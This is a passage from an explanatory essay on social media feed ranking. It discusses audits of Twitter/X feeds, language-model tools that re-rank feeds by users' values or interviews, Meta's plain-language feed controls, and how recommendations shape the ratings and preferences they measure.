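Comparing choices for now with choices for later gives a partial answer. Someone who wants to look cultured has a reason to pick a highbrow film for tonight as well as for next week, so a constant wish to impress would not create a difference between the two. But looking cultured is easier when choosing for next week, because she doesn't have to watch the film yet. The Quickflix customers had less reason to impress others, though they may still have been trying to impress themselves. Their queues were private, and a film they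 didn't want took up one of their three places.

Allcott and colleagues' time limits are the best evidence against the objection that people say they want to use their phones less only to look disciplined. If a participant sets a limit for that reason, the limit still applies to her the next day, and her phone records whether her use falls. Some participants may have set limits because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, but this becomes less likely the longer their use stays lower, since pleasing a researcher is a weak reason to give up 22 minutes a day for weeks.

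A person who exaggerates her love of documentaries to impress others may really wish she loved them more, which is the kind of preference about preferences that Armstrong wanted to weigh. Accepting a limit on clips would be some evidence that the wish matters to her. If she refused, the platform still wouldn't know whether she had been posing or wanted to stay free to change her mind.

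## Audits of the feeds people actually receive

Experiments with mock feeds can't show whether real feeds differ from what their users say they want. Researchers outside a platform usually can't change its algorithm, but they can run an algorithmic audit, which records what the algorithm shows to people who agree to take part.

### How an audit works

Participants install a browser extension that copies the top posts from their ranked feed. The researchers also collect a baseline, usually the newest posts from the accounts each participant follows. Participants, a language model, or both then judge the posts in each set.

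The baseline is necessary because people choose whom to follow. If a user's feed is full of angry posts, the algorithm may have picked them out, or she may follow angry people. Suppose 20% of the newest posts from the accounts she follows are angry, compared with 30% of the posts in her ranked feed. Her choice of accounts explains the 20%, and the algorithm is responsible for the other 10 percentage points.

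This division is approximate because the algorithm may have introduced her to some of the accounts she follows. A chronological feed also gives the most space to whoever posts most often, which she didn't choose either.

### Twitter in February 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter carried out a few months before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part up to four times, and collected 1,730 pairs of timelines. Each pair consisted of the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown the user and, fetched at the same moment, the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension copied the algorithm's tweets and covered the page while it did so.

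Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it affected their opinion of each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. These are standard deviations of users' average scores for their chronological timelines. Some anger appeared in 26% of ranked tweets, compared with 18% of chronological ones. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results.

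Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, since people in a good mood should be more likely to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Ranked tweets also made them feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) had released a preprint under the same title, and its supplement gives the answers about what users wanted to see:

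| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but rated the political ones lower (by 0.18), so the algorithm presumably did better with tweets about other subjects. Users still wanted to see more than half of the political tweets it picked.

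Overall, users wanted only about two more tweets in every hundred with the ranked feed, a tiny difference compared with its effect on behaviour. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service when their feed was ranked. If time spent measured what people wanted, the ranked feed should have been clearly better.

Heated language may not be the only reason users liked the ranked political tweets less. About 77% of participants leaned left, and the algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets they saw, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both timelines. Some users may have objected to seeing more tweets from the other side, even polite ones. The survey also asked about each tweet's anger and hostility, which may have made participants less willing to say they wanted angry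 tweets.

The ranking may not have depended only on engagement either. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, about 8% of all the ranked tweets, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the timelines came from that boost rather than from predictions of engagement. News agencies appeared more often in the chronological timelines. Reuters appeared 532 times there and 14 times in the ranked ones, probably because it posts so often.

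### Ranking twenty tweets by what users say

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if she didn't and 0 if she was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets in her two timelines, breaking ties at random. A second version broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to political opponents.

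| Average | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostile tweets win ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's score (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Tweets hostile to political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The simulation ranked tweets by users' scores, so those scores were bound to rise. The other rows show that ranking by stated preference also removed much of the anger and hostility that Twitter's algorithm had added, although the simulated feed still had slightly more of both than the chronological one. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available to the simulation.

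Hostility fell mostly because the simulated feed dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents, especially tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A feed ranked by users' answers might therefore be less hostile mainly because it is more one-sided.

On Facebook, Agan and colleagues had found the reverse for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference would have reduced the bias towards people's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly deliberate rather than purely automatic. People may also be less embarrassed to admit a preference for their own party than for their own race.

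The version that broke ties against hostile tweets shows how much of the ranking users' answers left undecided. Each pair of timelines contained only about 18 distinct tweets, and the average user wanted about 11 of them. Users' answers could therefore remove the tweets they didn't want, but chance often decided which of the rest made the top ten. Choosing the less hostile tweets in those cases cut hostile tweets from 9.3% to 5.4% without lowering users' scores or increasing the share of tweets from their own side. Users might have preferred one of the two feeds, but a question with three possible answers couldn't detect it.

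The main limitation is the small pool of posts. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more to choose from. The simulation also used each user's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, and such predictions can be inaccurate.

Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would spend less time on it. Milli and colleagues cite a later experiment in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter didn't reduce likes or shares, but they consider the evidence far from conclusive.

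### Personal values on X

A user's answers about individual posts may still reflect her immediate reactions. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature.

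In September and October 2024, researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each user's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts the user followed. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, an effect they call amplification.

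They compared users' values with the amplified values by rank correlation. For n values it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Suppose that a user ranks four values in the order caring, nature, security, tradition, and the algorithm amplifies security most, followed by tradition, caring and nature. Every value is two places out, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

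Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and this was the same for both parties. Their correlation with the amplified values was −0.150. If the rankings behave roughly like data from a bell curve, a correlation of 0.302 means that the two rankings put about 60% of pairs of values in the same order, and −0.150 means about 45%, compared with 50% by chance. So people follow accounts that fit their values moderately well, but X's selection from those accounts' posts tends slightly toward values they rank lower.

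| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Democratic and Republican users both thought the algorithm was closer to their values than it was. A second, preregistered study found a similar gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The result for Democrats therefore seems fairly reliable, but it's unclear whether the algorithm works slightly for or against Republicans' values.

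The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, societal security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. The estimates of amplification pool many users' feeds, so a negative correlation doesn't mean X has learned what each user dislikes. An algorithm that promoted posts about tradition to everyone would conflict with the values of anyone who ranks tradition low. If Democrats are more likely to rank it low, that alone could produce a gap between the parties.

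### Why replies can mislead

Epstein and colleagues think replies help explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts to argue with them. If the algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest, it will show users more posts to argue with, which will lead to more replies.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but they can have a large effect because Twitter's 2023 code, which Epstein and colleagues cite, weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. Suppose that a user takes 1,000 actions, of which 68 are replies and 932 are likes. If each like counts as 1, the likes are worth 932 and the replies are worth 68 × 27 = 1,836, or about two thirds of the total. (This is only an illustration, since the real score uses predictions and includes other kinds of engagement.)

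The evidence about replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 likes, reposts and replies to analyse, from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, the contrast between the parties rests on about 65 replies. They say their explanation still needs a causal test with more data. They also found that the posts with the most engagement across X fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. An algorithm that ranked popular posts higher could therefore produce a similar gap even if it did not use a user's own replies.

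Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news report from the university where much of the research took place, overstates the paper's finding by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Users liked and reposted far more often than they replied, and the posts they liked or reposted tended to fit their values.

Replies had looked more valuable in the earlier study of Twitter notifications, but its estimates relied on the "See less often" button. Someone who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes may never press it, in which case the model would count her replies as evidence of value.

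She may also welcome the argument. A user who ranks tolerance highly might think it important to answer intolerant posts, and her reply would then express her values even though the post conflicts with them. Replying takes effort, as Li and Gao point out, but people make that effort both to agree and to disagree. To tell agreement from disagreement, a platform would have to consider what the reply says or whom it addresses.

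### What X has changed

X has begun to take into account whom a reply addresses. On 13 July 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a change that made posts more visible to people who follow each other. He said the lack of this data had made replies feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

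X didn't reply when 404 Media asked about Epstein and colleagues' study in August. But Bier, who had by then left the job, confirmed in a post on X that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but said it no longer did. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, he called the system's prediction of replies the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get attention). He said X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

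Bier's admission supports the idea that angry replies were shaping people's feeds, since he was in a position to know. His claim about the improvement is harder to assess because he gave no data and didn't explain how X measured ragebait. When X announced the July change, Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that X hadn't disclosed how strong the boost was or how the company would judge success.

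The new weights X published in August also make replies count less. Both audits collected their data well before these changes, so they describe earlier versions of the feed. The changes also rely on a guess about what replies mean. People probably argue less with friends than with strangers, but boosting friends' posts also pushes down strangers' posts that a user would have been happy to discuss.

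### Two kinds of stated preference

For the feed as a whole, Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm worked slightly against users' values. The two audits asked different questions, so both findings could be true even of the same feed.

Suppose a user ranks caring for others first among her values but mostly wants football clips and jokes from X. If the algorithm shows her more football and fewer appeals for charity, she will want to see more of the posts in her feed, but the feed will fit her values less well. She might also put tolerance near the top of her list and still say she wants to see a post that mocks a politician she dislikes. A platform that used her answers about posts would show her more mockery than one that used her values.

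The studies also used the baseline differently. Milli and colleagues compared whole timelines, including tweets from strangers, while Epstein and colleagues looked only at which posts the algorithm picked from accounts people already followed. This difference makes their agreement about politics more striking. In 2023, left-leaning users got more right-leaning tweets from the algorithm than from their chronological timelines, and in 2024, the algorithm clashed more with Democrats' values than with Republicans'.

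Neither kind of answer is clearly closer to a reflective preference. A question about one post is specific, but users may answer it while still annoyed. A list of values is more considered, but it leaves out most of what people go to a feed for, and people may rank their values partly by how good they sound. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around values could become echo chambers, though he suspects many people also want to see a range of views. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool Epstein's group built that re-ranks feeds by the values users choose.

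Both audits were also brief. Milli and colleagues collected their data over 17 days, and Epstein and colleagues recorded engagement for a single day after collecting each feed. A user who says she doesn't want to see an angry post might find a calmer feed dull after a month, or she might stop missing the arguments. To find out, researchers would have to change her feed for a month and then ask her again.

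## Asking people to describe the feed they want

An audit can show that a feed differs from what its users say they want, but it doesn't change the feed. The alternative is to ask people what they want and build the feed from their answers. When Ekstrand and Willemsen argued for this in 2016, users could mostly ask only for things a platform had already labelled, such as accounts, keywords and broad topics. A language model can now check every post against a request in the user's own words, such as "calm news about my town, but no crime". That makes it practical to ask users directly for their reflective preferences, although they still have to work out what those are.

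### A slider for each value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask people about values, using the same 19 as the audit of X. GPT-4o, a language model, reads a post's text, images and links and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value. The user sets a weight for each value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), by moving sliders. The feed then shows posts in order of

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is the post's score on a value and each w is the user's weight. This is a weighted sum like a platform's ranking score, but the user chooses the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses instead of how she is likely to react to it.

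Suppose that a user gives caring a weight of 1, connection to nature 0.5 and reputation −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero. Two invented posts compete for the top of her feed:

| | Caring | Connection to nature | Reputation | Score, nature weight 0.5 | Score, nature weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a man describes looking after his sick father | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Post B, a celebrity films herself cleaning a beach | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |

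Post B scores 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 5, so the man's post ranks first. If she raises the nature slider one notch, to 0.75, the celebrity's post ranks first.

The scores are rough. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. The model is about as reliable as one person, but an ordinary error could reverse the order of two posts a point apart. A post also scores 0 on a value whether it is unrelated to that value or attacks it. A user tired of posts mocking religious traditions can't use the tradition slider to remove them, because they score the same as unrelated posts, such as football results.

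Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the feeds that resulted. In the first experiment, 141 X users answered a questionnaire about their values, then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts from their own "For You" timeline. One kept X's order, and the other put posts expressing one of the participant's top values first. Participants had to say which feed contained more of that value. In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves, then tried to identify the feed their settings produced from new posts. The researchers randomly assigned them to move one slider, up to five, or all 19.

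Guessing would be right half the time. If we assume that people either recognised the feed or guessed, we can also work out how often they really recognised it:

| Feed ranked by | Right answers | Implied rate of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider the user had changed | 72.6% | 45% |
| Several sliders the user had changed | 61.5% | 23% |

Changing more than two or three sliders didn't make recognition much worse. The researchers suggest people find it hard to keep several values in mind at once. The feeds may also have become blends in which no value stood out, since each was ranked from a pool of only about 210 posts. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In the first experiment, participants were right about caring 90% of the time but did no better than chance on "respect", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

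The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, tau averaged 0.06, so the rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give a tau near zero, so this result doesn't show that X's ranking conflicts with those values. The negative correlations in the audit of X are better evidence of a conflict.

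The experiments also don't show that people would rather read the new feeds, because participants were asked to recognise a feed, not choose one. Their slider settings matched their own values only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire scores. Some of the mismatch must be noise, and the rest is what we would expect if people want different things from a feed than from life in general.

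### An interview about a feed

With sliders, the designer decides in advance what users can ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) let people describe a feed in their own words to a language model that interviews them. The first questions are about purpose, such as whether the user wants posts that teach her something or help her relax. The next are about topics, including borderline ones, since someone who wants science posts may love astronomy but dislike human biology. The last are about other qualities, such as tone and depth. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

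The model turns the conversation into a specification for scoring posts from 0 to 1. One participant asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The resulting specification reserved scores of 0.8 and above for posts such as a short factual summary with some background and a link to a reputable source. A calm headline with no link or context could get up to 0.2, and a rumour presented as fact got 0.

A language model ranks posts in two passes. It first removes posts that are irrelevant or that the user has ruled out, then scores the rest against the specification, and the feed shows them in order of score. When the researchers combined the two passes, posts on a forbidden topic could score highly by meeting the user's other wishes. For example, if a user wanted witty posts but no sport, a very witty post about football might have reached the top.

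All 400 participants began by describing a feed with minimal instructions. Chance then determined whether they had the interview or wrote a second description with a list of things to consider, such as purpose, topics, mood and content to avoid. Each person compared the feeds from her two descriptions, which contained 20 posts each from the social network Bluesky:

| | Interview | Written form with guidance |
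|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from the first description | 29% | 28% |

The written form made no significant difference. Many people barely changed their descriptions, and some couldn't tell the two feeds apart. The interview feed also had more posts that participants liked (56%, compared with 50% in the first feed) and fewer that they disliked (22%, compared with 28%).

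Some of the improvement came from participants supplying simple facts. One wanted to know what was happening in "my community" and, when the interviewer asked where that was, said northeast Ohio. Another had asked for scores and trade rumours without naming a sport, and his first feed was mostly about soccer. Both already knew what they wanted but had forgotten to mention it. Questions about purpose and mood come closer to eliciting reflective preferences, but the results don't show how much each kind of question contributed.

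The interview could also make a feed too narrow. Some people who preferred their first feed found the interview version repetitive. One participant wanted posts about Star Wars and got unrelated ones, because few posts in the pool met all his conditions and the extra conditions diluted the main one. The system drew on at most 20,000 posts, so a platform with more posts would have less of this problem.

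Participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. While they waited to see the feeds, those who had done the interview already felt more successful than those who had filled in the form (17.1 against 15.1 on a 20-point scale), and this confidence could have affected their ratings.

The system scores posts one at a time, so it can't act on wishes about the whole feed, such as a balance of subjects or, for the woman who watches clips in bed, a time to stop.

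### Profiles that language models write

Because interviews and sliders take effort, a platform could instead have a language model describe a user's interests from her past behaviour and let her correct the description. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tested how accurate such profiles are. Eight models read histories of what people had watched, liked and skipped, listed each person's interests, and cited videos as evidence.

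An interest counted as supported if the model could cite at least two deliberate responses (such as likes or shares), three long views, or one deliberate response and two long views. It did not count if the user had skipped too many similar videos. A separate language model first removed citations that had little to do with the interest. The researchers then grouped interests into broad categories, so that three interests in basketball counted as one.

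The models invented interests that the history didn't support and missed interests that it did. On artificial users, whom the researchers assembled from the histories of real people with similar tastes, missing interests was the larger problem. The history supported 82% of the interests listed by DeepSeek-R1, the most precise model, but DeepSeek-R1 listed only 44% of the supported interests that at least one of the eight models had found. The 44% overstates the share it found, because it leaves out interests that all eight models missed.

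Fostiropoulos and colleagues conclude that every model's main weakness is missing users' interests, but their results for 593 real users are less clear. For six of the eight models, fewer than half of the listed interests had support in the users' histories, so invented interests were a serious problem too. These users had also named their interests in a survey. About 62% of the interests in DeepSeek-R1's profiles matched something the user had named, and the profiles covered 60% of what users named.

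Most of the unsupported interests failed because the model miscounted and cited less evidence than its instructions required. This should be fairly easy to fix, since ordinary software can count likes and the language model can then name the interest. The eight models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better.

Even a perfect profile would describe only behaviour. The woman's profile would list comedy clips, and plenty of evidence would support that entry. But she can read a line such as "late-night comedy" and delete it, which she can't do with a vector of numbers.

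### What Meta's apps now offer

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes Your Algorithm, which gives users an AI-generated summary of this kind, showing the topics that influence their recommendations. Users can type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and a change in one place now applies to all three. Some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change that preference.

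Facebook got its own version in October 2026. Users can "directly add and manage the topics" they want in Feed and Reels, according to a Meta post quoted in Business Today's *Your feed, your control*. They describe their interests in their own words, and language models interpret the descriptions (WAM, *Meta introduces new feature to customise suggested Facebook content*, 2026). Users enter these requests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

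Facebook has offered feed controls since at least 2014, when Meta's *More Ways to Control What You See in News Feed* (2014) announced new settings and more options for hiding stories. By 2021, users could mark favourite accounts, switch to the most recent posts, or "snooze" a person or group for a while, according to Meta's *More Control and Context in News Feed* (2021). Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, now called "Interested" and "Not interested". Most of these controls apply to a particular account or post. The new controls, which let users describe the feed they want, also let them ask for a subject that has never appeared in their feed, such as beekeeping.

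### Whether earlier controls worked

The best evidence on this comes from a 2022 Mozilla study of YouTube, in which more than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. The study randomized which signal, if any, the button sent to YouTube. Compared with sending nothing, "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, "dislike" about 12%, and "don't recommend channel" 43%.

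One reason may be that a button press is ambiguous. Someone who rejects a video about a politician may be tired of the politician, the presenter or politics altogether. A written request can specify which, so the new controls could work much better. But YouTube could also have given its buttons more influence and chose not to, and clearer requests don't make a platform give them more weight. Instagram gives no figures on how many people use Your Algorithm or how much it changes what they see.

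Controls also help only the people who use them. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicts that most people won't, even though they want more control. It adds that AI-recommended Reels have been driving Instagram's gains in engagement, so wide use of the feature could reduce viewing time. The article is commentary, not a measurement, but its prediction fits the low adoption that the Knight-Georgetown Institute noted. Some people try to steer the feed through their behaviour instead. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which users liked other things hoping to see less of what they disliked.

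### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose the woman with the clips asks for more about the deep sea. The app adds 0.30 to the score of any post on a topic she has requested (all the numbers are invented). A comedy clip has a predicted response of 0.70 and a deep-sea documentary 0.50, so the documentary now ranks higher, with a score of 0.80. But she still taps most of the clips she sees, and after a few weeks the app's prediction for clips has risen to 0.85. The clips then rank above the documentary again, although she never withdrew her request.

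A larger bonus would keep the documentaries first for longer. But if it were large enough to outweigh any behaviour, someone who had lost interest in the deep sea would keep getting documentaries until she remembered to change the setting. The right size for the bonus depends on whether her taps mean she has changed her mind or is failing to do what she intended, and the log doesn't show which. Instagram promises that recommendations will adapt to a user's choices, but doesn't explain how much weight it gives those choices relative to what the user does afterwards.

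Threads, another Meta app, avoids part of the problem by letting requests expire. A request made through its Dear Algo feature lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples are passing interests, such as wanting more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a television show one hasn't watched yet. Three days is sensible for a basketball game, but a person who wanted less celebrity gossip permanently would have to repeat her request about 120 times a year, including in the weeks when her resolve was weakest.

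A platform could also ask users what to do when their requests and behavior conflict. If a user requested less comedy on Sunday but has tapped 40 comedy clips by Thursday, the app could show her both facts the next morning and let her choose which to follow. Meta's *User Control* lists a simpler option on Threads, where people can create separate feeds for chosen topics or accounts. If a user has one feed for comedy and another for science, the app doesn't have to infer from one evening's taps which she prefers in general, though she still has to decide which feed to open.

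### Preferences that form during the interview

All these methods assume that users already have preferences, but people may form them while answering. A person who has never thought about whether she likes her science news neutral or with a little humour will probably pick one if an interviewer asks. The specification then includes her answer as if she had held that preference before the interview.

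Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and that some copied and pasted them. The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. Everyone wrote the first description in the same way, but people who went on to the interview rated the posts from that first description lower than people who went on to the form did. The interviewees may have realised what they really wanted, or acquired new demands that the first feed could not meet. The first feed may also have looked worse beside the better one. If the interview gave people new demands, the fact that 48% preferred the interview feed is weaker evidence for the method, because a feed built to meet those demands will do well with people who have just formed them.

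The designers reply that suggestions are useful because they shape preferences. Few people can describe an ideal feed from scratch, and a concrete example gives them something to accept or reject. They want systems to present suggestions as provisional, to let people say that they aren't sure or don't much care, and to let them revise their answers after seeing the feed. Their own system lets people revise their answers only before it builds the feed.

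This is a good reply to the idea that a preference must exist beforehand to count. A reflective preference may well not exist until a person has deliberated. But the preference they reach can depend on who guides the deliberation. The interviewer's examples are a frame, in Goldin and Reck's terms, and an interviewer that offers humour as an example will produce funnier feeds than one that offers expert analysis. The risk of leading questions therefore arises here too.

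A platform could test this by interviewing similar users with different sets of examples, chosen at random. If the resulting specifications were much the same, the examples would matter little. If they differed, people could try each other's feeds, and their ratings would show whether the differences affected what they enjoyed. Repeating the interview a month later would show whether the answers last. Popowski and colleagues studied only a single session, but they suspect that more specific preferences may be less stable.

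Even an impartial interviewer can't make people reflect. Popowski and colleagues worry that some users, given full control, would ask only for the equivalent of sweets and leave out the vegetables. They suggest that the system could propose more nourishing feeds, or at least put the choice to the user explicitly. Proposing feeds would bring the designer's view of what is good for users into the interview, while users given an explicit choice could still choose the less nourishing feed.

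## When recommendations change the preferences being measured

An interview can create the preferences that a platform hoped to record, and an ordinary feed may do the same. The items a system shows a user affect what she does, and the system uses her behavior to pick the next items, forming a feedback loop.

Such a loop can change the click log even if the user's preferences stay the same. Suppose she clicks 12% of the comedy clips she sees and 10% of the documentaries. An app starts by showing her equal numbers of each, then fills each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks. The ratio of comedy clips to documentaries grows by a factor of 1.2 every day, so after ten days it is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, and the feed is 86% comedy. Someone who looked only at her click counts would think she had nearly given up on documentaries, but dividing those counts by the number of items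 of each kind she was shown would give the same click rates as on the first day.

Recommendations can also change the user, in at least three ways:

| What changes | Example | A test that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating | She enjoys a documentary as much as she would have anyway, but gives it four stars instead of three because the app predicted 4.5 | Show people false predictions at random and compare their ratings of the same programme |
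| Her beliefs about an item | She now expects to like the documentary, so she watches it | Ask what she expects from films she hasn't seen |
| Her tastes | After a month of documentaries, she enjoys them more than she used to | Give people different feeds for months, then offer everyone the same items |

All three can raise the documentary's score in the next round, but only a change in tastes affects how much she would enjoy it.

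### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating next to a film. Based on psychological research on conformity, Cosley, Lam and colleagues suspected that these predictions influence how users later rate the film. If so, those ratings would be less useful for making recommendations to others. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), they showed people false predictions and measured how far their ratings moved.

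*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments on this question. In the first two, participants watched television programmes and rated them straight afterwards. The predicted ratings they had seen acted as anchors, raising or lowering their own ratings in proportion to how far the predictions had been distorted. This influence also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so a meaningless number on the screen would not have had the same effect.

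A simple version of this linear effect is

reported rating = own rating + k × (prediction − own rating)

where k is the strength of the anchor. Take k = 0.3 (an invented figure) and a viewer who would have given a programme 3 stars. If the system predicts 4.5, she reports 3.45. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the log shows an error of only 1.05. Anchoring therefore makes a recommender look more accurate than it is, and the flattery is greatest for the systems that people trust most.

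The distorted rating then goes into the training data. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that this lowers the quality of later recommendations, and explores an algorithm that adjusts the ratings after users submit them. In the example, a platform that knew k could recover the original rating:

(3.45 − 0.3 × 4.5) / 0.7 = 3

In practice, k would vary with each user's trust in the system. The adjustment also assumes that the high prediction changed her rating but not how much she enjoyed the programme. If the prediction had made her enjoy it more, subtracting its effect would understate her enjoyment.

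Ratings alone can't show which of these happened. The same researchers later found that an extra star on a song's recommendation raised what participants would pay for it by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, so the effect is more than a quirk of the rating scale. But a buyer who is unsure about a song may reasonably treat the stars as information about it, in which case the recommendation has changed her beliefs but not her tastes.

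### What people expect before they choose

People choose films before they know how much they will enjoy them, so they rely on their expectations. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied these expectations on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university research lab. They randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they expected from films they hadn't seen. This let them separate the effect of learning that a film exists from the effect of learning that the site recommends it.

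Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, and the increase was larger than exposure alone could explain. Recommendations changed what users expected, and those expectations explained what users watched. Recommendations also prompted users to look for more information, and reduced uncertainty about the films users had been least sure of.

A standard model of learning explains why predicted ratings should change users' expectations most for unfamiliar films. A user expects a film to be worth 3 stars, and the site predicts 4.5. If she knows little about the film, she might give her own guess and the prediction equal weight, which raises her expectation to 3.75. If she already knows a lot about it, she might give her own guess four times as much weight as the prediction, which raises her expectation only to 3.3. Someone who watches anything she expects to be worth at least 3.5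 stars would then watch the unfamiliar film but not the familiar one, even though her tastes have not changed.

Inferring tastes from clicks is harder when recommendations determine what a user gets to try. A user who ignores documentaries may dislike them, or she may wrongly expect to be bored. If the app assumes she dislikes them and stops showing them, she never finds out whether she would enjoy them, and the absence of clicks seems to confirm the app's first guess. Wrong expectations about a film she does watch are less of a problem, because she can correct them after seeing it.

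*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) publishes data on such expectations so that other researchers can predict them and study how recommendations change them. According to the paper, any platform with a recommender could collect the same kind of data. Platforms would have to ask users more questions, but the answers would help distinguish users who don't want documentaries from those who have never been given a reason to try one.

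### Clicks as messages to the algorithm

A user may also click to influence what she sees next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas et al., 2024) distinguishes naive users from strategic ones. A naive user tries to get the most from the item in front of her, while a strategic user tries to get the most from all the recommendations she expects to receive, given how she thinks the algorithm works.

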